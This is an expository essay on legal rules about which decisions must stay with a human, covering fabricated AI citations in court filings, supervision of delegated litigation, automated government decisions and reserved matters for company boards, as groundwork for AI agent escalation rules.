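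Software can check compliance with Act 61 more easily than compliance with *Shinal*. Under Act 61, a hospital system can compare the name on the consent record with a register of licensed staff, which will not include an AI agent. Under *Shinal*, the system could have confirmed that the surgeon and the patient had an appointment, but the purpose of their conversation was for the surgeon to find out whether the patient understood. Shinal had signed a consent form, but a signature is poor evidence of understanding.

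### The lawyer's signature

American federal courts require a lawyer to sign each document filed for a client. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure as it stood in 1989, the signature certified that the lawyer had read the document and, after reasonable inquiry, believed it was well grounded in fact and law.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), Ray LeFlore signed papers alleging that Marvel and others had forged his client's signature on documents giving them rights to a film script. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery to put to the jury, and fined LeFlore's firm $100,000 for not investigating properly. The judge later moved half the fine to LeFlore because the firm had not existed for much of the case.

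The US Supreme Court held that the firm owed nothing. Justice Scalia wrote that a signing lawyer cannot leave the check to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer declares that he "personally has applied his own judgment". He reasoned that the rule was meant to impress on signers their "personal, nondelegable responsibility", so only the signer could be punished. Justice Marshall, the only dissenter, thought that lawyers might take more care if their carelessness could also cost their firms money, and that firms would monitor them better.

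In 1993 the rule-makers adopted Marshall's result. Rule 11 now makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but the signer still has to make the inquiry.

Courts have had many occasions to apply the rule to citations invented by AI. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas, two briefs contained false quotations and citations. One brief relied on *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. Its case number belonged to a social security appeal that the same judge had heard. Sandeep Seth had used generative AI to research and draft the brief and had not checked the results.

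Five lawyers had signed, and the court found that all five had broken Rule 11. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, had never looked at either document. David Cooper, the local lawyer, received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but relied on his colleagues for the citations. The court adjusted the sanctions to each lawyer's part in the violations and released one lawyer from any further penalty.

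A filing system that checked only for signatures would have passed both briefs, because each had five. Software could also have looked up each case and searched it for the quoted words, which would have exposed *Hockett* in seconds. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and several of the real cases in the Lexos brief did not support it. The court also noticed that its docket still listed a sixth lawyer as active more than a year after his death, so a name in a required field is weak evidence that anyone is checking.

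Personal punishment does not always make signers careful, though Scalia hoped it would. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes from *Bunce v. Visual Tech. Innovations*, in which a Pennsylvania lawyer had already been sanctioned once for citing made-up cases. In March 2026 the court ordered him to justify the citations in a later motion, after his opponent complained that he had cited another made-up case.

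English courts take the same position without relying on a signature. BIICL's *AI Fabricated Citations and the Legal Profession* describes *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases with fictitious citations that the High Court dealt with together in June 2025. The court told lawyers that they remain personally responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whatever tools they use to draft it. Lawyers may still delegate the writing of a whole argument to software, provided they then check it.

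### Who carries on the litigation?

In England and Wales, only people who are authorised or exempt may "carry on the conduct of litigation". The Legal Services Act 2007 calls this a reserved legal activity, a term unrelated to the matters that boards reserve. Anyone else who does it commits a crime and is in contempt of court.

*Mazur* arose from a dispute over legal fees between Julia Mazur, Jerome Stuart and the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A senior employee of a law firm had done much of the litigation work without being an authorised solicitor. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that an unauthorised person could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates them, had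 both argued for this distinction.

Law firms had worked differently for well over a century. Many legal executives, who qualify by a different route from solicitors, had run cases under supervision and now risked committing an offence. Their professional body, CILEX, had not taken part in the case and learned of the ruling only when the court published it, but it obtained permission to appeal. Law centres, which give free advice to poorer people, supported the appeal and warned that the ruling might force some of them to close.

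The main issue in the appeal was whether an authorised person had to approve each step in advance. Miller and Nelson (2026) recount in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* that the Law Society first argued for what the court called "universal prior approval", then withdrew the argument. The SRA accepted that strict protocols could sometimes replace approval. Miller and Nelson, who acted for CILEX, saw this concession as fatal. They argued that if a clerk may start a claim that no solicitor has approved, this can be lawful only because the solicitor is still responsible for it.

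On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed with CILEX. Its summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), defines the statutory words "conduct of litigation" as the tasks and "carry on" as "direction and control of, and responsibility for, those tasks". A paralegal who files a claim for a solicitor is therefore doing a litigation task, but the solicitor is carrying on the litigation. The court found nothing in the 2007 Act to suggest that Parliament meant to end the old practice of delegation.

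The solicitor must still supervise properly, and how closely depends on the work. The solicitor should approve each act in advance for some tasks, but regular meetings and sampling may be enough for routine ones. The judges left the details to the regulators. An unauthorised person who is really running the case alone commits an offence. Lady Justice Andrews put the test as whether that person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual" (quoted in Civil Litigation Brief, *Mazur Matters 58*, 2026).

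It is less clear that poor supervision is itself a crime. The Law Society at first indicated in its guidance that it could be, but Legal Futures reports that the Society revised this after the court amended its ruling. Coupland (2026) confirms that there will be no further appeal in *Mazur*.

The court also had to address earlier cases about people who represent themselves, who may run their own litigation but may not delegate it to an unauthorised outsider. This rule is close to the old maxim. The mechanical exception applies here too, since a postal worker who delivers a claim form is not conducting litigation. In *Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services* (2018), the court treated the line between mechanical help and taking responsibility as a question of fact and degree.

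The restricted tasks are also fewer than the word "litigation" suggests. They include formal steps such as issuing a claim and serving documents. The parties in *Mazur* more or less agreed that legal advice, letters to the other side and gathering evidence were unlikely to be restricted. Much of what an AI agent could do for a litigator therefore falls outside the restriction, although the lawyer's other duties still apply.

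### Does *Mazur* reach software?

The case concerned unauthorised persons, and an AI agent is not a person. On the simplest view, this helps the solicitor, because filing a claim through an AI agent is no different from filing it through a website, and the solicitor carries on the litigation in both cases.

But that is only true if the solicitor directs and controls the work. Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, points out that the 2007 Act does not define when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to run the case. A system might choose the next step, write the pleading and file it, while a solicitor barely checks its work. Datoo compares this solicitor to a fuse, which directs nothing and is there to absorb a failure. A paralegal who ran the case this way would commit the offence. If software runs it, there may be nobody to charge unless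 a court decides that the company operating the software has carried on the litigation.

The division between tasks and responsibility seems to apply to AI agents too, since it never depended on who performed the tasks. The court's confidence in light supervision is harder to extend to them. It rested on long experience with human clerks, who can lose their jobs and who can tell a solicitor at a weekly meeting that something in a file worries them. An agent can write a report for the meeting, but if it has misunderstood the file, the report will probably repeat the mistake.

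Sampling is easier to transfer. If a share *p* of an agent's files contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one of them is roughly:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When one file in 100 is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a bad one, and it takes about 300 files to reach 95%. Sampling therefore protects poorly against rare mistakes, and it depends on the supervisor recognising an error. It works much better against an error that the agent repeats in every file.

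The SRA's *Effective supervision*, revised in June 2026, includes a fictional example of a repeated error. Six paralegals advise clients on leases from a template. The developer changes its standard lease, and nobody updates the template for more than five years. The supervising partner looks at a file only when a paralegal asks about it, and the paralegals don't know anything is wrong. Properly reading one randomly chosen file would probably have revealed the problem. The guidance therefore recommends that samples include work the supervisee has not raised, which is good advice for supervising an AI agent too.

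The guidance also describes something close to an escalation rule. A firm may direct its staff through a standard process if that process sends every "non-standard" issue to the supervisor. In another example, staff at an injury firm may write to medical experts and summarise their reports, but the solicitor decides whether a report is adequate and whether it helps the claim. Software could enforce that division by stopping each file when a report arrives. The "non-standard" rule is much harder to enforce because the term has no clear boundaries, and the lease example shows that staff can miss a non-standard issue entirely.

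Regulators have been less specific about AI. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI* reports that, after the High Court's ruling, the Law Society questioned whether AI could lawfully make key decisions in a case and asked the SRA for urgent advice. The revised guidance tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI looks like, ensure "appropriate human review" and keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. It does not specify which decisions an AI system may make. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), adds that relying on AI output is no excuse for false citations. The regulator received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

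### Garfield's terms

The SRA had to be more precise when Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm, applied for authorisation. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA approved it in spring 2025, before the High Court decided *Mazur*. The process took eight months, according to the Law Gazette.

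Under the main terms set out in an SRA news release, Garfield may take a step only when the client has approved it, and it cannot propose case law. The firm must have processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest, with closer oversight during the launch. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.

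The client, who need not be a lawyer, approves each step. A plumber with an unpaid invoice can confirm that the customer owes £3,000 and decide whether to sue, but probably can't tell whether the claim form is correct. The solicitors must make sure it is. The published terms do not require them to approve every document in advance, which fits the graded supervision that the Court of Appeal later accepted.

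Software can enforce the requirement for client approval by refusing to file anything without it. The ban on case law also needs no human reviewer if the firm can reliably keep citations out of the output. The ban prevents the kind of error that got the lawyers in *Lexos* into trouble. It probably does Garfield's clients little harm because small debt claims seldom depend on case law, but it would make an agent nearly useless in a patent dispute.

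## When may a machine take an official's decision?

Garfield's clients chose the firm and can veto each step it takes. People who claim a benefit or receive a tax bill have no such choice. Public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, therefore sets its own limits on who may decide. A decision by the wrong official may have no legal effect, whereas the carelessly run lesson in *Woodland* could lead to damages.

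### Deciding in a minister's name

Many British statutes give a power to a minister even though officials will take nearly all the decisions. The authority for this practice is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition factories, and a civil servant decided on their behalf to take one. The company, Carltona, argued that a commissioner should have decided personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene thought ministers' functions "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and noted that there must have been thousands of requisitions. He also relied on ministers' constitutional responsibility for their departments.

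When an official decides under the Carltona principle, the decision counts as the minister's own. The official is therefore not a delegate, and the maxim against sub-delegation does not apply.

The principle probably does not cover software, because Lord Greene had in mind "responsible officials of the department" and an AI agent is not an official. A department could call the agent a tool, but would then have to identify the official who used it to decide. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt by expressly allowing automated decisions. For example, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain of the Secretary of State's decisions, provided an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

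### The order against Gerry Adams

On 21 July 1973, a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried to escape twice and received sentences of 18 months and three years. In 2009 he learned of newly released papers in which a government lawyer had advised, in 1974, that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each detention personally. Adams appealed, and both sides assumed that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in July 1973, had never considered his case.

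The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the 1972 legislation. One paragraph allowed a detention order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. The next required an order "of the Secretary of State" to be signed by the Secretary of State or a junior minister. Lord Kerr thought Parliament must have deliberately separated making the order from signing it, so that a junior minister could sign an order but only the Secretary of State could decide to make one.

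The seriousness of the power supported this reading, because it allowed detention without trial, possibly indefinitely. In an earlier case about winding up companies, a judge had treated seriousness as irrelevant to whether a minister must act personally. Lord Kerr thought this was wrong and used seriousness as evidence of what Parliament intended, but he did not suggest that a minister must exercise every serious power personally.

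He also considered the workload. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every detention order himself, so the task was evidently manageable. By contrast, the courts had let junior ministers fix the minimum terms of life prisoners. The department had to consider 274 of these prisoners in 1990 alone.

Departments usually automate because they have too many cases, and under *Carltona* a large number of cases is a reason to let others decide. But the life prisoners' cases went to junior ministers, who also answer to Parliament. A heavy workload may therefore justify sharing decisions among more people, but not handing them to a machine.

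Parliament has since reversed the result. Section 46 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023* treats junior ministers as always having had the power to make these orders. The High Court found sections 46 and 47 incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, as Anderson confirmed for the government in *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026). But both sections stay on the statute book until a replacement becomes law, according to The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025). Clauses 89 and 90 of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would replace them and keep their intended effect. 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026) records the Bill's second reading in the House of Lords on 2 December 2026.

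The reversal covers only these detention orders, so a court can still apply Lord Kerr's approach to other statutes. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests the government may have to reconsider its general assumption that officials can act for a minister unless the statute clearly prevents it. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that no such presumption exists.

The Northern Ireland Secretary defended the reversal partly by arguing that Whitelaw would have made the same decision on the same material. Benn (2025), in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, also attributed the Supreme Court's ruling to the lack of Whitelaw's personal signature, although the legislation expressly let a junior minister sign. An approval log can cause the same confusion between signing and deciding, since a click on "approve" proves no more than the signatures in *Lexos* did. If reaching the same outcome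 were sufficient, a department could replace any minister with an agent that agreed with the minister often enough. Parliament may have chosen a particular person because it wanted that person to take the decision seriously and answer for it.

### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned whether anyone had made the decision stated in a computer-generated letter. Pintarich owed a large tax debt, including interest. A tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest because the letter had been sent by mistake.

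Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the remaining interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court rejected this, holding that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like a decision, but the officer had never made up his mind to cancel the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with technology, now that computers could do some or all of the work without human thought. He also worried about letting an authority issue what looked like a decision and later disown it because no official had thought about it. The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal.

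Justice Kerr's dissent seems better suited to AI agents. On the majority's view, the less attention an official gives the agent's letters, the more easily the authority can avoid being bound by them. Pintarich was also worse off than a company's supplier, who can rely on the apparent authority of the company's buyer. But the dissent would burden the authority, which would have to honour some mistakes or go through a proper process to undo them. The authority would therefore have a good reason to stop the agent before a letter goes out.

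Like the British Social Security Act, some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the named official's. This settles whether a decision exists, but a person affected by the decision may still have grounds to challenge it.

### Germany's line at discretion

German law has a general rule on which decisions a machine may take alone. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows fully automated administrative acts only if a legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

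Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions for acting are met. If an official "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules, the official can also choose to issue a warning instead. An authority has a margin of judgment when the courts leave it part of the assessment of whether the conditions are met. The usual example is marking an essay in a state examination. A computer can mark a multiple-choice paper because the marking requires no judgment.

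The legislature added section 35a in 2017, but authorities have rarely used it. The few practical examples in *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) are motor vehicle registration and broadcasting-fee notices. The broadcasters' provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats section 35a's ban on discretion and margins of judgment. German lawyers also count traffic lights as automated administrative acts, because a red light is an order to stop.

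A big advantage of section 35a as an escalation rule is that the legislature decides in advance which types of decision are suitable for automation, so the agent never has to work out whether its own case involves discretion. A policy engine can treat those types as an allowlist.

A decision can require judgment even when the law leaves no discretion. For example, a statute may require an authority to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. The authority has no discretion, and a court can review the whole decision, but applying those words takes as much judgment as many discretionary decisions do. Some scholars would read section 35a as excluding such cases from automation, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the provision's history doesn't support this reading.

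Conversely, an official may formally have discretion even though the facts leave only one lawful answer, or internal guidelines already fix how the authority will use that discretion. Automation may then be lawful. An engine that searched statutes for the word "may" would block automation in these harmless cases but allow it for decisions that depend on the "prevailing public interest".

The line also partly reflects what computers could do when the legislature drew it. German authorities mostly use deterministic programs, which follow fixed steps and suit standardised decisions. A language model can write a plausible assessment of the public interest, which weakens the technical case for the line. But people may still reasonably want an official to weigh the public interest, and the law can require this however good the models become.

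A purchasing company would find section 35a far too strict. Choosing between two toner suppliers involves discretion, so an agent limited to decisions without it could do little more than reorder the same toner from the same supplier.

The German tax code offers a more useful model. It allows automated tax assessments "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe three ways in which a case reaches a person:

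- A risk-management system flags it as unusual, using criteria that the tax office keeps secret.
- Staff pick it in a random check.
- The taxpayer asks for a person by filling in a special section of the return.

Each trigger leaves a record that software can read. The random check can find errors that the risk system misses, and the taxpayer may know about circumstances that neither would detect. Keeping the risk criteria secret makes it harder for people to avoid the system, but also harder to tell whether it picks sensible cases. A company could copy all three triggers by also letting suppliers ask for a manager.

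If an authority automates an act without the required legal basis, the act is normally unlawful but not void, and a court may overlook the breach. The defect is more serious if the act required discretion, because nobody exercised it, and the act may then be void. The authority cannot repair a breach by having an official approve the act afterwards and must start a new procedure.

Neighbouring rules vary. Bavaria's 2022 digital law omits the ban on discretion, but authorities must check their algorithms regularly and offer people advice and hearings offline. Austria currently requires a human to approve each administrative decision, according to the notes to a draft law on fully automated decisions, published by the Austrian Parliament.

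### When a score settles the outcome

Section 35a restricts only full automation. German law places few limits on software that recommends a decision to an official, even though officials may simply follow the recommendation. European data protection law has had to address the same gap.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers companies as well as public bodies. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

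The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to argue that a decision is not "solely" automated because a person is added at the end. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. It argued in effect that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily in refusing a loan. Otherwise both companies might have avoided having to explain the score, Schufa because it had decided nothing and the bank because it did not know how Schufa calculated it.

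This result is sensible, but it is harder to check than whether a person was involved. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite one commentator's objection that applicants may struggle to prove how much a score influenced the decision. An organisation could at least count how often its staff depart from the score. If they do so twice in 10,000 cases, the score probably determines the outcome. The score might also be very good, however, so the organisation cannot tell from the count whether its reviewers add anything.

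In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally take significant decisions this way if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

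For most decisions, this means a person becomes involved after the act instead of before it. That is reasonable for a refused loan, which the bank can grant a week later. It would be little use to someone whose electricity supplier had cut off the power to a medical device.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would reword Article 22 as a list of permitted cases and make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the present wording, someone can argue that a bank never needs to automate a decision that an employee could make.

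### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government tests gravity directly. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a system. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Likely impact | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
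| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human |

The impact can be on people's rights, health or economic interests, among other things. Unlike the purchasing company's table of spending limits, the directive takes account of reversibility. Once a department has the score, software can apply the rule without judgment.

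The department that wants the system answers the questionnaire, and most of the judgment is in those answers. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about mitigation can deduct 15% from its impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% then falls to about 47%, moves from Level III to Level II, and no longer needs a human to take the final decision. The deduction rewards departments for good safeguards, but a wrong decision may be just as hard for the person affected to reverse.

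The level also applies to the whole system. Suppose an agent handles student grants at Level II, and one applicant will lose a university place unless the money arrives by Friday. The level stays the same even though the stakes are much higher for this applicant. A department would need something like the German tax triggers to identify such cases.

### Putting the tests in order

Tests based on statutory wording, discretion and gravity can conflict. A decision may involve no discretion but do serious harm, or involve a lot of discretion but have little effect. An authority that wants to use all three tests could start with the wording, because a statute that requires a particular person to decide still applies when the stakes are low or the calculation is simple. It could then consider discretion, and finally harm.

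For an imaginary city council, a lawyer might fill in the table like this:

| Decision | Must a named person decide? | Discretion? | Harm if wrong | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a resident's parking permit | No | No | Low | Decide |
| Pay a £50 hardship grant | No | Yes | Low | Decide within published guidelines, with review on request |
| Demand repayment of a £6,000 benefit | No | No | High | Prepare the demand and send it to an officer |
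| Close a care home | Yes, a director | Yes | Very high | Gather information only |

Germany's general rule would not allow the agent to decide on the hardship grant unless the guidelines removed all real choice. Canada's approach probably would, because the stakes are low. That seems better here, since a family that needs £50 for food may prefer an imperfect decision today to an official's decision next month. The benefit demand involves only a calculation, but more is at stake, so the council should not treat it like a parking permit.

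### Robodebt and the Australian reform

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a simple calculation went badly wrong. From 2015, the government compared welfare records with annual income figures from the tax office. When it did not know what someone had earned each fortnight, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six months, when they earned nothing. Averaging spreads the income across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The student then appears to have earned wages while claiming benefits and receives a demand for money they don't owe. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so the average did not prove a debt.

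The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the practice and began issuing refunds. Blycha and colleagues cite the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme as documenting large-scale harm from automated decisions made without adequate legal control.

A test of discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, since a person either owes a debt or does not. A test of gravity might have sent each demand to an officer, but an officer told to apply the same income averaging would have approved the same unlawful debt. The useful human work was finding out what someone had earned, and before the scheme staff had done more to investigate discrepancies, including by contacting employers. An escalation rule for debt demands therefore needs to stop the agent when fortnightly income is missing, whatever the size of the debt. Somebody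 must also check that the formula is lawful before the agent uses it.

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, publicly available explanations and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit them. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Narrower amendments to the Privacy Act take effect on 10 December 2026. They will require agencies and many businesses to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make or substantially assist, but will not require a human to take any of those decisions.

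## Which decisions do company boards keep for themselves?

A company board writes most of its own list of reserved matters and can revise the list at its next meeting, whereas a minister cannot change a statute that requires the minister to decide in person.

Some items come from statute. For example, the Companies Act 2006 requires a UK company's board to approve the annual accounts. Others come from the articles of association, the main part of the company's constitution, or from an agreement that gives a shareholder a say in certain decisions. The board adds the rest in its own schedule.

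UK boards need a schedule of reserved matters because they usually start with a very wide power to delegate. Under the model articles for public companies, which apply unless a company adopts different ones, directors may delegate any of their powers under the articles to any person, on any terms they think fit. They may also authorise that person to delegate further, which the old maxim against sub-delegation would otherwise forbid.

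The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code for listed companies, which must follow its detailed provisions or explain why they have not. The 2016 edition called for a formal schedule of reserved matters. The current edition, from 2024, calls only for a written and public account of the board's responsibilities. The advice to keep a schedule is now in the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024, last updated on 2 December 2026), which suggests that a schedule will help the board plan and make clear who decides what. The guidance is not mandatory and does not prescribe the schedule's contents.

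### Limits in Delaware and Germany

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, puts some limits in statute. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board of human directors manages each company or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Section 141(c) lets the board give its powers to a committee of one or more directors. In companies formed since 1 July 1996, a committee can do anything the full board can, with two exceptions:

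1. It may not approve, or recommend to stockholders, any action that the statute expressly requires the company to put to them, other than electing or removing directors.
2. It may not adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw.

Older companies have more exceptions unless their boards opt into the newer rule. For example, their committees may declare a dividend only if the board's resolution, the bylaws or the certificate expressly allows it.

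Software could recognise a change to the bylaws fairly easily. The first exception is harder to recognise because stockholders must vote on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, and no figure defines "substantially all".

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees management but may not take it over. Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the articles or the supervisory board to list types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent, but leaves the choice of types to the company. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can ask the shareholders to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. An escalation rule for an AI agent could usefully include a similar way to appeal, since otherwise it may be unclear whether the agent can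 take a refused request to someone else.

A board can consent to transactions in advance so that it doesn't have to consider each one. *§ 8 DSLBSa Zustimmungspflichtige Geschäfte* (gesetze.legal), part of a German bank's statutes, let the supervisory board consent beforehand to a class of transactions, or to any transaction that met set conditions, and withdraw that consent later. Delaware has a narrower rule, under which a director can sign a consent that takes effect when a specified event happens within 60 days, and can revoke it until then. Software could check the conditions or detect the event, and the decision would still be the board's.

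### Issuing shares within fixed limits

New shares dilute the existing ones, so issuing them is normally a board decision. However, section 152(b) of the Delaware Code lets a board delegate that decision to "a person or body" if its resolution fixes the maximum number of shares, the period for issuing them and the minimum consideration (the least the company must receive in return). Within those limits, the delegate chooses the number, timing and price.

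Section 157(c) applies the same approach to options, which let their holders acquire shares later. The resolution must set periods and minimum prices for both the options and the shares. Neither section lets the delegate issue anything to itself.

Suppose a board authorises its finance director to issue up to 100,000 shares by 30 June 2027, for at least $20 each. If the finance director has already issued *s* shares under the resolution, a new issue of *n* shares at price *p* on date *t* is within the limits when:

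*s* + *n* ≤ 100,000, *p* ≥ $20 and *t* ≤ 30 June 2027

A policy engine can check all of this from the company's records. It can also block an issue to anyone with the finance director's name, though it would need ownership records to identify a company the finance director controls.

The board can tie its limits to outside facts if the resolution clearly sets out how those facts affect the limits. For example, it can set the minimum price at 90% of that day's closing price. But the maximum number, period and minimum price may not depend on the delegate's own decisions or actions, because a delegate who could change the limits at will would not be bound by them. For the same reason, an AI agent should not be able to edit the limits in its policy engine.

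An AI agent probably cannot be the "person or body" to which a board delegates under section 152(b). Section 141(b) requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human, whereas section 152(b) says only "person", so a company could presumably be the delegate. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and "body" more naturally means a committee than a computer program. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, writes that existing law generally requires a company's organs to be human officials or collective bodies, and recognises a computer program as an instrument through which someone acts. A board that delegated to an AI agent would risk a dispute over whether the resulting shares were valid.

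A safer arrangement is to make the finance director the delegate and have the agent prepare the paperwork. The board could also set all the terms itself, leaving no discretion to delegate. For example, it could resolve to issue 1,000 shares at the closing price to each engineer who completes a year's service, and software could then carry out the resolution.

It is less clear whether the number of shares could depend on an AI agent's assessment of each engineer's work. The statute's definition of "facts" is open-ended and includes "the occurrence of any event", so a lawyer could argue that the assessment counts as a fact. But the resolution would have to state clearly how the assessment determined the number, and a court might still conclude that the board had handed the decision to the agent.

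These sections are a good model for an agent's permissions even where no shares are involved. The purchasing agent that buys toner has a limit per order and another per supplier, but its authority never expires. If it had an end date, someone would have to review the limits before renewing them.

### Sorting a published schedule

Mitie is a British company that cleans, guards and maintains other organisations' buildings. Its board last approved the *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* on 26 January 2026. Clause 3 contains 85 items, counting each lettered entry once and, under "People", each numbered entry.

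The table below sorts the items by how software could recognize that a proposed act falls within them. An item is a named act if the type of act or document is enough to show this, and a numerical threshold if a size or percentage decides it. All other items count as open-textured, including those that combine a named act with a vaguer one, such as approving the budget "including any material changes". Another reader might classify a few items differently.

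| Part of the schedule | Named act | Numerical threshold | Open-textured term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and management | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Structure and capital | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Financial reporting and controls | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Internal controls | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corporate governance | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Delegation of authority | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquisitions, disposals and contracts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
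| People | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Policies | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **52** | **1** | **32** |

The named acts include "declaration of the interim dividend", "appointment or removal of the Company Secretary" and approval of the "share dealing code". A company can stop its AI agents from performing most of these acts without complex checks, by not giving them the tools to do so. For example, a purchasing agent that can only place orders cannot declare a dividend.

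Mitie's list of reserved matters has only one numerical threshold. The board must engage with shareholders when "more than 20% or more" of the votes cast oppose a resolution. This wording leaves unclear whether exactly 20% counts, so a programmer would have to ask. Mitie keeps its financial limits in a separate document, the Delegated Authorities Register, which the board also approves.

Of the 32 open-textured items, 16 depend on a word of degree, which in 12 cases is "material". Three of those 12 refer to the Register, so Mitie may have defined the word with a figure there. The other 16 items are mostly continuing duties, such as "assessing and monitoring culture", which involve no single act that software could stop.

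Another item defines "material" transactions by listing categories from the Listing Rules, including "class 1" and "class 2". Those classes depended on the size of a deal relative to the company. The Financial Conduct Authority dropped both labels from the rules in July 2024. A company secretary can work out what the board meant, but software that looked up the terms in the current rules would not find them.

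The hardest item for an AI agent to apply covers everything "likely to have a material impact on the Company", whether on its finances, operations, strategy or reputation. An act that matches nothing else on the list may still be reserved for the board under this item, so an agent that finds no other match can't be sure it may go ahead.

The board also reserves the power to change the schedule. Otherwise, an executive could take over any of the board's decisions by deleting it from the schedule.

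### Who may hold a veto?

Someone outside the boardroom, or a founder who wants to keep control, can also set the list of decisions that need approval. In April 2014, the day before shares in the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his prior written approval for 18 categories of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, paying most dividends and renaming the company.

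Four of the 18 categories in Moelis's list contain a figure, compared with one of the 85 in Mitie's schedule. This may be because Moelis might have had to enforce his list against the company in court, whereas a board interprets its own schedule.

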